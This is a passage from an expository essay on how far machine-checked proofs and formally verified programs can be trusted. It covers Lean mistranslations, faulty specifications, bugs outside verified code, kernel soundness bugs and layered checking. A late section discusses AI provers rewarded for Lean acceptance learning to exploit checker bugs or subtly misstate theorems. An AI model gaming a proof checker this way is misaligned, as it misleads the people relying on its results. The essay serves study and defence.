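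Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a solution can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a long written proof and a Lean proof, and said the Lean code formalized the paper's results.

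One lemma in the paper concerns a function F on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. The operator N differentiates in a certain fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses derivatives up to order m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it requires bounds on one more order of derivatives of F.

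The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers:

1. Taking m derivatives multiplies the wave by at most about |k|ᵐ.
2. Undoing N multiplies it by at most about 1 + |k|.
3. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F limits the original wave to about 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴.

Together these leave about 1/(1 + |k|)³. Its sum over all pairs of whole numbers is finite because the exponent is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof reuses a general result that gives an exponent of 4, so it needs a fifth derivative. In this case, the written bound holds, but Lean has checked only a weaker one.

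A second, larger mismatch is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The written and formal proofs use different methods and reach different bounds, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

The Lean theorem about Navier–Stokes stands, as Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, only that the Lean proof doesn't show that it is. The Lean proof settles whether solutions can break down, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately. The same is true of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, where the Lean proof and the lead paper use different methods to show that an exceptional sphere exists.

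### What an undecidability theorem implies for practice

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". They start by imagining a textbook with an endless list of polynomials. For the polynomial in position e, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solutions in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

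The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, when the equations have at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n exists, even if it could determine whether any ordinary program eventually stops. More elaborate versions of the definition make the question harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI system can always either translate a sentence faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation.

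The theorem is sound, but its practical consequences are limited. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every sentence in an infinite family designed to be difficult, but still allows one that is right about nearly everything mathematicians write and returns "I don't know" for the rest. Mathematicians can't decide every sentence in that family either, and they usually prove that a number exists before using it.

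A translator can also avoid the problem by including the assumption in the statement, such as "n exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Lean can accept this as a statement before anyone knows whether n exists. Anyone trying to prove it must then show that n exists, and may never manage to. This moves the undecidable question from the statement to the proof, where mathematicians already expect questions they can't answer.

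The example is more useful as a warning about default values. Bastounis and colleagues give an equation, x₁ + x₂ = n, that has solutions for every n, so the number the book defines doesn't exist. They write the definition with Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, n is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

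Bastounis and colleagues draw their best evidence about practice from Lean users' comments on a Meta project. Meta's researchers announced in 2026 that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the project among the year's milestones. The project reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user could not find a single statement there without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry results the project had proved were already in Mathlib. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the Lean statements meant the same as the originals. A few users' comments don't measure the quality of all 26 books, but they show that the code can compile while a large share of the statements are wrong.

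### Catching a mistranslation

The most direct defence is to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is practical when most of those definitions come from Mathlib, which contains over 100,000 of them, according to Hales. For its public benchmark, Lean therefore asks for problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. Even a careful reader can miss a mistake, especially when a symbol such as "/" doesn't have its usual meaning.

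A second method is to test the definitions by proving small facts about them. Trying to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the problem with the polynomial definition, because Lean gives x + 1 a coefficient of 0 for x². In the competition problem about repeating words, trying to show that ababab… has minimal period 2 would have exposed the contradiction. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are supporting facts of this kind. The project also regularly runs AI provers on its statements and their negations. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

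Two people can also formalize the same claim independently and then prove that their versions are equivalent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention two definitions of a "perfect set" in different versions of one collection. One spells out the condition in terms of closed sets and cluster points, and the other uses Mathlib's definition. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent.

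This comparison has to be between definitions, or between statements that nobody has yet proved. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4, so proving them equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Independent versions can also share a mistake, for example if both authors forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

Using a result in a larger proof is another good test. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a lemma from a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. An AI coding assistant had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2). Lean evaluated 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which gives 1, so the formal inequality contained n instead. Tao reviewed the translation, which compiled and looked right. The AI system AlphaProof proved the lemma very quickly, and someone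 pointed out only afterwards that it was the wrong lemma.

Tao notes that a person might have noticed that the proof was suspiciously easy, whereas an AI tool may simply finish it. But he also expects that the mistake would have come to light later, because the rest of the project needed an inequality with n^(3/2) and the proof that tried to use the lemma would have failed. Mistakes in the intermediate steps of a formal proof are caught this way as long as the final theorem is stated correctly. No later step uses the final theorem, so a mistake in its statement would not cause any proof to fail, and somebody has to read the statement to check it.

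## Verified programs with a wrong or incomplete specification

To verify a program is to prove that it meets a formal specification. The specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. The proof shows that every input satisfying the precondition gives an output satisfying the postcondition.

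The midpoint calculation in binary search is a small example. The precondition is that low and high are whole numbers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,647, and the postcondition is that the midpoint lies between them. The repaired line is low + (high − low) / 2. The difference high − low is between 0 and high, so it fits in an `int`. Half of it, rounded down, is between 0 and high − low, so adding it to low gives a number between low and high. This argument covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs. It fails for the original line, (low + high) / 2, because low + high may not fit in an `int`.

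A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. For a loop that finds the largest item in a list, the invariant could be that the stored value is the largest item so far. At the end of the list, the invariant becomes the postcondition. Some proof systems cover only runs that finish, so in those systems a program that loops forever meets every postcondition.

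A correct program may also lack a proof because nobody has managed to write one. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 small tasks with specifications in Lean. For each program that passed its tests, the model then had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and up to 50 to refute it. It proved 29 correct, refuted none, and left 113 undecided. Newer systems can prove far more, but failing to prove a program correct still doesn't show that it is incorrect.

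### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the specification of a sorting program is that its output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. Adding a requirement about the length or the values helps, but not enough. For the input 2, 1, 2:

| Output | In order | Same length | Same values | Rearranges the input |
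|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The missing clause is that the output must rearrange the input.

A specification can also be too strong. If it requires each item to be larger than the one before, no rearrangement of 2, 1, 2 satisfies it, so no sorting program can be verified against it. Adding a precondition that the input has no repeated items would make a proof possible, but the proof would not cover lists like 2, 1, 2. If the precondition also required the input to be in order already, a program that returns its input unchanged would pass.

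Some requirements are hard to specify formally. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses verified versions of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. The proofs show that the result has the right length as the programming language counts characters. But a Hebrew letter with several marks can count as several characters while filling only one space on the screen, so the Lean version adds too little padding. Proving that text looks aligned would require formalizing Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long, and perhaps fonts too.

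### Specifications for 500 real bugs

Bug reports are vaguer than a task like sorting, whose meaning everyone agrees on. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task is to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that cut off part of some histograms. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot, with each side touching at least one point. Without the second condition, a box that is much too large would pass.

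An AI system built each specification in stages:

1. An agent reads the bug report, the tests, the buggy code and the fix that the project adopted. It writes the specification and translates the buggy and fixed code into a language that the verifier can handle.
2. For each existing function that the fix calls but doesn't change, the agent writes an axiom, which is an assumption about what that function does. A fuzzer runs the real function to look for violations, and the verifier tries to complete the proof using the axiom. The agent revises it until both succeed.
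3. Mechanical checks, which the researchers call gates, confirm that the fixed code verifies and the buggy code doesn't. Most small mutations of the fixed code must also fail, and the proof must not contain placeholders.
4. In further gates, language models look for correct code that the specification rejects, wrong code that it accepts, and inputs that violate an axiom. A program also compares the translated fix with the real one on at least 100,000 inputs.

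Ma and colleagues name three connections that no proof can establish: between the specification and what people wanted, between each axiom and the real function, and between the verified translation and the Python patch that the project would run. The gates test all three, but the researchers acknowledge that the overall guarantee is not a proof.

They then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the official tests on 85.0% of them when given only the bug reports. A language model wrote extra tests to find differences between these patches and the adopted fixes, and only 58.2% of tasks still had a passing patch. The difference is 134 patches, which is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and 31.5% of the 425 passing patches, though the paper describes the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches. The evidence against these 134 patches comes from tests, not proofs, and some may differ from the adopted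 fix only where the bug report left the choice open.

The next results are averages over three verification systems, except where the model had no verifier:

| What the model had | Tasks passing the official tests |
|---|---|
| Bug report only | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
| The locations of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

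A correct specification helps partly because it shows which code to change, but that explains only about 3 points of the 10-point gain. Much of the rest may come from clarifying ambiguities in the bug report, since a specification in structured English raised the score further, to 97.8%.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. When they added stricter checks, the score fell to 94.2% with formal specifications and 80.0% with English ones, but the two groups had different checks. A patch in the English group failed if a search found any difference from the adopted fix. In the formal group, the code had to satisfy the specification, and a panel of language models had to agree that the patch matched that code. A patch that differed from the adopted fix on a point outside the specification could therefore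 fail the English group's check but pass the formal group's.

The model was much worse at writing specifications than at meeting them. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote from the bug report alone passed an audit by three language models. About 13% ruled out the intended behaviour, and at most 4% accepted buggy versions of the functions they described. The main fault, in 42.5%, was leaving out part of what the bug report asked for. In the sorting example, the model would rarely write a specification that accepts an empty list, but it might specify the sorting function and leave out the function that displays the result.

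The quality of a specification is still a useful clue to the quality of the patch. In the runs where the model wrote both, 49.5% of the specifications passed the audit when the patch resolved the issue, compared with 7.7% when it didn't. Learning that a specification passed the audit therefore multiplies the odds that its patch passed the official tests by about 6.4.

Pre- and postconditions can't express every code change. The method produced a full set of checked specifications and proofs for 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Most of the others only renamed or moved code, or changed something else that a specification of inputs and outputs doesn't cover.

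### Half of a benchmark's specifications were wrong

People also write faulty specifications. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written reference specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited it with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They judged 80 of the reference specifications to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Such errors could let a wrong program pass verification or make a correct program impossible to verify.

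CLEVER also tests whether a model can write specifications. The model has to prove that its version is equivalent to the reference, which seems a demanding check. But the check rejects a correct specification if the reference is wrong, and it rejects a reasonable reading of the problem if the reference uses another. It also accepts two equivalent specifications that no program could satisfy. Claude wrote specifications that the audit counted as valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. (The agents themselves judged validity, and the researchers inspected their work.)

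For 105 problems without a match, Claude wrote 290 more specifications based on different readings of the description, but only 15 matched. Two people can therefore easily formalize the same request differently without either making a mistake in logic.

Property-based testing can find some of these faults with little effort. The tester generates inputs, pairs each with right and wrong outputs, and checks that the specification accepts only the right ones. For the sorting program, pairing the input 2, 1, 2 with an empty output would expose the missing clause. Sosso and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues used such a method on CLEVER in 2026 and flagged 18 problems, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak. The later audit found 80, so even if those included all 18, the method found fewer than a quarter of them.

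### Bugs just outside the proof

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression library, and verified it in Lean. A main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, but the proofs also cover details of the compression format.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent and 16 fuzzers. The author removed the theorems and documentation first, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code. They found two bugs elsewhere.

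The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can specify a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, which makes the sum wrap round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. The same kind of overflow broke binary search. The runtime bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

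The second bug was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which had no theorems. The reader uses the size listed in a ZIP file for its contents without checking it, so a false size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem is much better evidence that the verified code's output is right than the clean fuzzing results are.

The same pattern had appeared in 2011, when researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a random program generator. They found more than 325 bugs, mostly in ordinary compilers. They also tested CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's behaviour. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. They also found that CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number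 inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have, although a later tool rejected it.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and files, 3 were in specifications, and 2 were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified communication protocols.

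A proof can also be about a model that doesn't match the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude to model the way Etcd, a widely used data store, implements an algorithm called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. Its output passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Verifying compiled code avoids translating the source by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 entry points don't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of the processor and operating system. A function that never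 crashes but always returns the wrong answer would still meet this specification.

### The dispute over libcrux

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, was largely about what the phrase covered. In late 2025 libcrux gave wrong results on some platforms, and Kobeissi (2026) writes in *Verification Theatre* that this caused messages to fail to decrypt in Signal's software. In February 2026 Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), published further vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and asked whether formal verification researchers habitually promised too much.

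Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), explaining that the proofs cover only certain modules and that the late-2025 bug was in unverified fallback code. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also described nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, which has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C. The developers had twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

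Symbolic Software responded by reporting three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The first concerns a step that expands a d-bit number x by computing 3329x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half of 2ᵈ to 3329x, divides by 2ᵈ, and drops the fraction. The specification instead adds 1,664, which is correct for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

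The specification is wrong, but Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly by claiming that it is wrong for every input at all five listed values of d. When d is 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

The second fault is also in a specification, which leaves out a conversion and so adds two polynomials in incompatible representations. The third is a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit.

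Symbolic Software itself says the running code is right in both specification cases, so nobody could have soundly proved that the code matched these specifications, and trying would probably have exposed the errors. But Cryspen's build process "admitted" the relevant modules by default, accepting their claims without checking the proofs. It treated the false lemma the same way, although Cryspen's documentation listed the lemma's module as fully verified. The three faults show that the documentation was wrong about what Cryspen had verified. None of them shows that verified code gave a wrong answer, so they don't refute Bhargavan's claim if it was about running code.

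Kobeissi later listed thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine was a counter that wraps round to zero, so that the software reuses values that must never repeat. One of the four was a wrong description of a multiplication, which other proofs relied on as an axiom. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their limits and whether they routinely ran the proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for verification.

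The companies also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes but later adopted them. Bhargavan promised clearer documentation, and flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes him as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

### Whether anyone can prove a program correct

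In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification could not earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read, simplify, teach and use its proof, and nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also argued that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal, and that real programs are too large and change too often for proofs to keep up.

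Defenders of verification replied that a machine can check a tedious proof more reliably than a reader can. They also argued that programmers could develop a program and its proof together, which would keep both simpler.

James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but only observation can show how a running program behaves, because it is a physical process. Many verification researchers answered that they had never claimed otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that the problem arises wherever people apply mathematics. For example, an engineer's calculations describe an idealised bridge, and they are useful to the extent that the real bridge resembles it.

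People have verified large programs, contrary to the prediction that nobody would. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of compiled code from Signal's library libsignal. They did this only for a small test program, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody needs to read them if Lean's kernel is sound, which answers the complaint about tedious proofs.

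The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. In Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library that AI systems wrote and verified, people likewise reviewed the specifications by hand but not the proofs. Half of CLEVER's published specifications looked wrong once somebody examined them closely, which suggests that De Millo and colleagues were right about the value of readers, at least for specifications.

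Recent evidence supports a narrower version of Fetzer's point. The Lean runtime and CompCert's model of the PowerPC both did not match what the proofs assumed about the machine. But these were ordinary mistakes in software and its description that people could find and correct, so they don't show that useful proofs about physical machines are impossible.

De Millo and colleagues also worried that proofs wouldn't keep up with changing programs, and this remains relevant. A March 2025 change to libcrux, meant to replace an unproved assumption with a proof, introduced the false lemma. The build skipped checking that module because it was on a list of slow modules.

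## What a proof checker takes on trust

Lean accepts a claim without a proof if the author writes `sorry` in the proof's place. This lets the author postpone a difficult step and use the claim in later theorems as if it were proved. Lean gives a warning where the `sorry` occurs, but a theorem in another file that depends on the claim still gets the blue double tick that Lean's editor shows beside a finished proof. A user who sees the tick has to find out what the proof assumed and whether the software that accepted it was working properly.

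### From a file to a verdict

Lean turns a file into a checked theorem in stages:

1. The elaborator translates the author's notation into Lean's logic. It also runs tactics, which are programs that fill in parts of a proof.
2. This produces a proof term, which is the complete formal proof.
3. The kernel checks the term against the rules of the logic.
4. Lean stores the theorem and its proof in a compiled file that other files can import.

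As long as the kernel rejects every invalid term, it doesn't matter if the elaborator and the tactics are full of bugs, or if the author is an AI system that nobody trusts. People can then concentrate on getting the kernel, one small program, right, even if others write millions of lines of tactics and proofs. The idea goes back to Robin Milner's "LCF approach", which lets users write their own proof-building code without compromising correctness (Paulson 2017).

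The kernel still depends on things it cannot check, starting with the axioms. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks a member of any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` makes things equal if they are equivalent in a chosen sense, as 3 and 15 are on a 12-hour clock.

If the axioms and rules contradicted one another, Lean could prove anything. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction. But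 Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so we always have to take the logic partly on trust.

The kernel is also a compiled program, so its results depend on the compiler, the runtime, the memory and the processor. The overflow found through lean-zip was in the runtime. Some proofs rely on the compiler more directly, through native evaluation. Lean compiles a long calculation, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, instead of having the kernel work through the calculation rule by rule. This can be much faster, but a compiler bug can make a false statement provable.

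### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference sets out four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean build, or blue ticks | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, with no `sorry` in it | Imported files contain no `sorry` or unsound axioms, and their authors are honest |
| Listing the axioms | Reveals any `sorry` or extra axiom that the proof depends on, in any file | The authors of imported files are honest |
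| Replaying the stored proofs | Catches theorems that Lean recorded without the kernel checking them | The stored files are intact, and no imported code has compromised the computer or changed what the statement means |
| Comparing with a trusted statement | Catches deliberate cheating, and bugs that only some of the kernels have | The trusted statement is right, the logic and the tools are sound, and no bug affects every kernel used |

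The last two levels exist because a Lean file can do more than state theorems. It can define its own notation, which can make a familiar-looking statement mean something else, and it can run programs while it compiles. Buzzard explains on Xena that he put Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

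The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover then submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which it checks outside the sandbox. It confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that each chosen kernel accepts the proof.

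### Two spurious proofs in 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it.

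Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel, which his team maintains, was missing a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did make that check, but the week-old version that accepted the file had an unrelated bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug already had a fix, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file.

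The release note for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), warns that even a proof submitted to comparator could exploit the bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was translated from the kernel's, so the two checkers were not independent in that part.

More bugs turned up that summer. Patrick Hulin had already found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team fixed it on 22 July, and it did not affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. Some of the summer's kernel bugs could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker, according to release notes in the Lean Language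 Reference.

In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* attributes this to a text-handling function rather than to the kernel. The function's compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic, and native evaluation turned this mismatch into a contradiction, which proved the theorem. Lean showed blue ticks for the theorem, but the list of axioms contained a fourth item, which native evaluation had added. The Lean team merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch five days after it.

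Listing the axioms was enough to expose the Fermat proof, but catching the Collatz proof required a second checker with no bug of its own that would let the proof pass.

### Why misstatements are commoner than kernel errors

Both spurious proofs were deliberate demonstrations. Only special code that bypasses the elaborator's checks could trigger the kernel bugs that de Moura describes. Anyone who wrote the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary Lean source would have got an error message. Neither de Moura nor Trail of Bits reports a case in which one of these bugs let through a false theorem that somebody was sincerely trying to prove.

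That is not a measured error rate, since an accidental false pass might go unnoticed for years. Rechecking old proofs with new kernels gives better evidence. A mathematically verified kernel now checks all of Mathlib, nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds, and de Moura doesn't mention any theorems that it rejected. If it accepts them all, none depends on a bug in the official kernel.

Mistakes in statements are much easier to find. In the random sample from *Formal Conjectures*, 3 of 100 statements were weaker than they should have been. *The Footprint Moved* describes the website Artificial Wasteland's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

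One would expect mistakes in theorem statements to cause more false results than bugs in the kernel. Everybody uses the same kernel, so each new proof tests it again, and one repair protects all later users. But each new theorem needs a new statement, and often new definitions, which perhaps only one person has read. An honest mistake in a proof also gets past the kernel only if it happens to coincide with a bug, while a mistake in the statement can get through even when the kernel works correctly.

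### Simpler, verified and independent kernels

Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The Collatz bug was in the kernel's rules for inductive types. The proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 derive such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. The derivations are laborious to program, but a mistake in them can't create a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends these two systems or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

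Paulson also doubts that storing complete proofs for a second checker is worth the memory. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug from OpenAI's search. Those bugs came from people looking for them, not from a mistaken research proof, so Paulson could still say that ordinary work has rarely needed a second checker, but the case for using one on proofs that may be dishonest now looks strong.

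Another approach is to verify the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, which is a little circular. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it, and other kernels can check the same proof.

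Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to be in Rust's as well, so running both kernels protects against most such faults. Both still rely on the same processor unless the user runs them on different machines.

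Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command runs them all. Size is becoming the main obstacle to rechecking proofs, so the ones people are least able to read may also be the hardest to recheck. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to that size.

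### Provers that search for whatever passes

Lean's manual distinguishes "honest" proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but are trying to produce a valid proof, from "malicious" ones that exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output, a proof that exploits a bug to get a false theorem accepted earns the same reward as a valid proof, so the model could learn to exploit bugs without any intention to deceive.

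The distinction changes what a pass is worth, because the false-pass rate f depends on where the wrong proofs come from. Suppose a kernel has an undiscovered bug that one in a million honestly mistaken proofs would trigger by accident. A system that keeps trying until something passes might find the bug for one false theorem in ten. If a theorem has only a 1% chance of being true, and both kinds of prover always succeed when it is, a pass has these effects:

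| Prover | False-pass rate | Probability that the theorem is true after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but fallible | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Searches for any pass | 10% | about 9% |

A second kernel also helps less against a search than against accidental errors. If two kernels have unrelated bugs, an accidental error is extremely unlikely to trigger both, but a search can look for a proof that does. The Collatz file triggered two bugs at once. Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the file appeared so soon after somebody had reported nanoda's bug, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

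Later in 2026, two people who work on formal methods bet $256 on whether a false machine-checked proof would survive expert scrutiny. For the pessimist to win, someone must publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator within a year, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a bug or subtly misstates the theorem.

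The pessimist argues that companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs, that such training regularly produces models that cheat, and that creative attacks tend to get past any defence eventually. The optimist also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks experts will spot a fake quickly. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation has to use a limited set of unusual commands, which people can search for. A faulty definition also tends to cause errors when somebody inspects it in another way. For example, converting the one in the Collatz file back into ordinary source code exposed it. This defence is more convincing for a short file than for 13 million lines, where a few suspicious ones are easier to hide. An undetected fake also can't count in the bet, so the optimist could win either because experts caught every false proof in time or because they missed one completely.

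## How much confidence one or several checks justify

People who doubt a passing result usually ask for another check. A second pass adds as much confidence as the first only if the two checks miss different errors, and they often miss the same ones.

In the earlier example of a thousand pieces of work, a check passed 588 of the 600 correct pieces and 100 of the 400 wrong ones, so a pass meant about an 85.5% chance of being correct. A second check with the same error rates passes 576 of the 588. If its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first check, it also passes 25 of the 100 wrong pieces:

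576 / (576 + 25) ≈ 0.96

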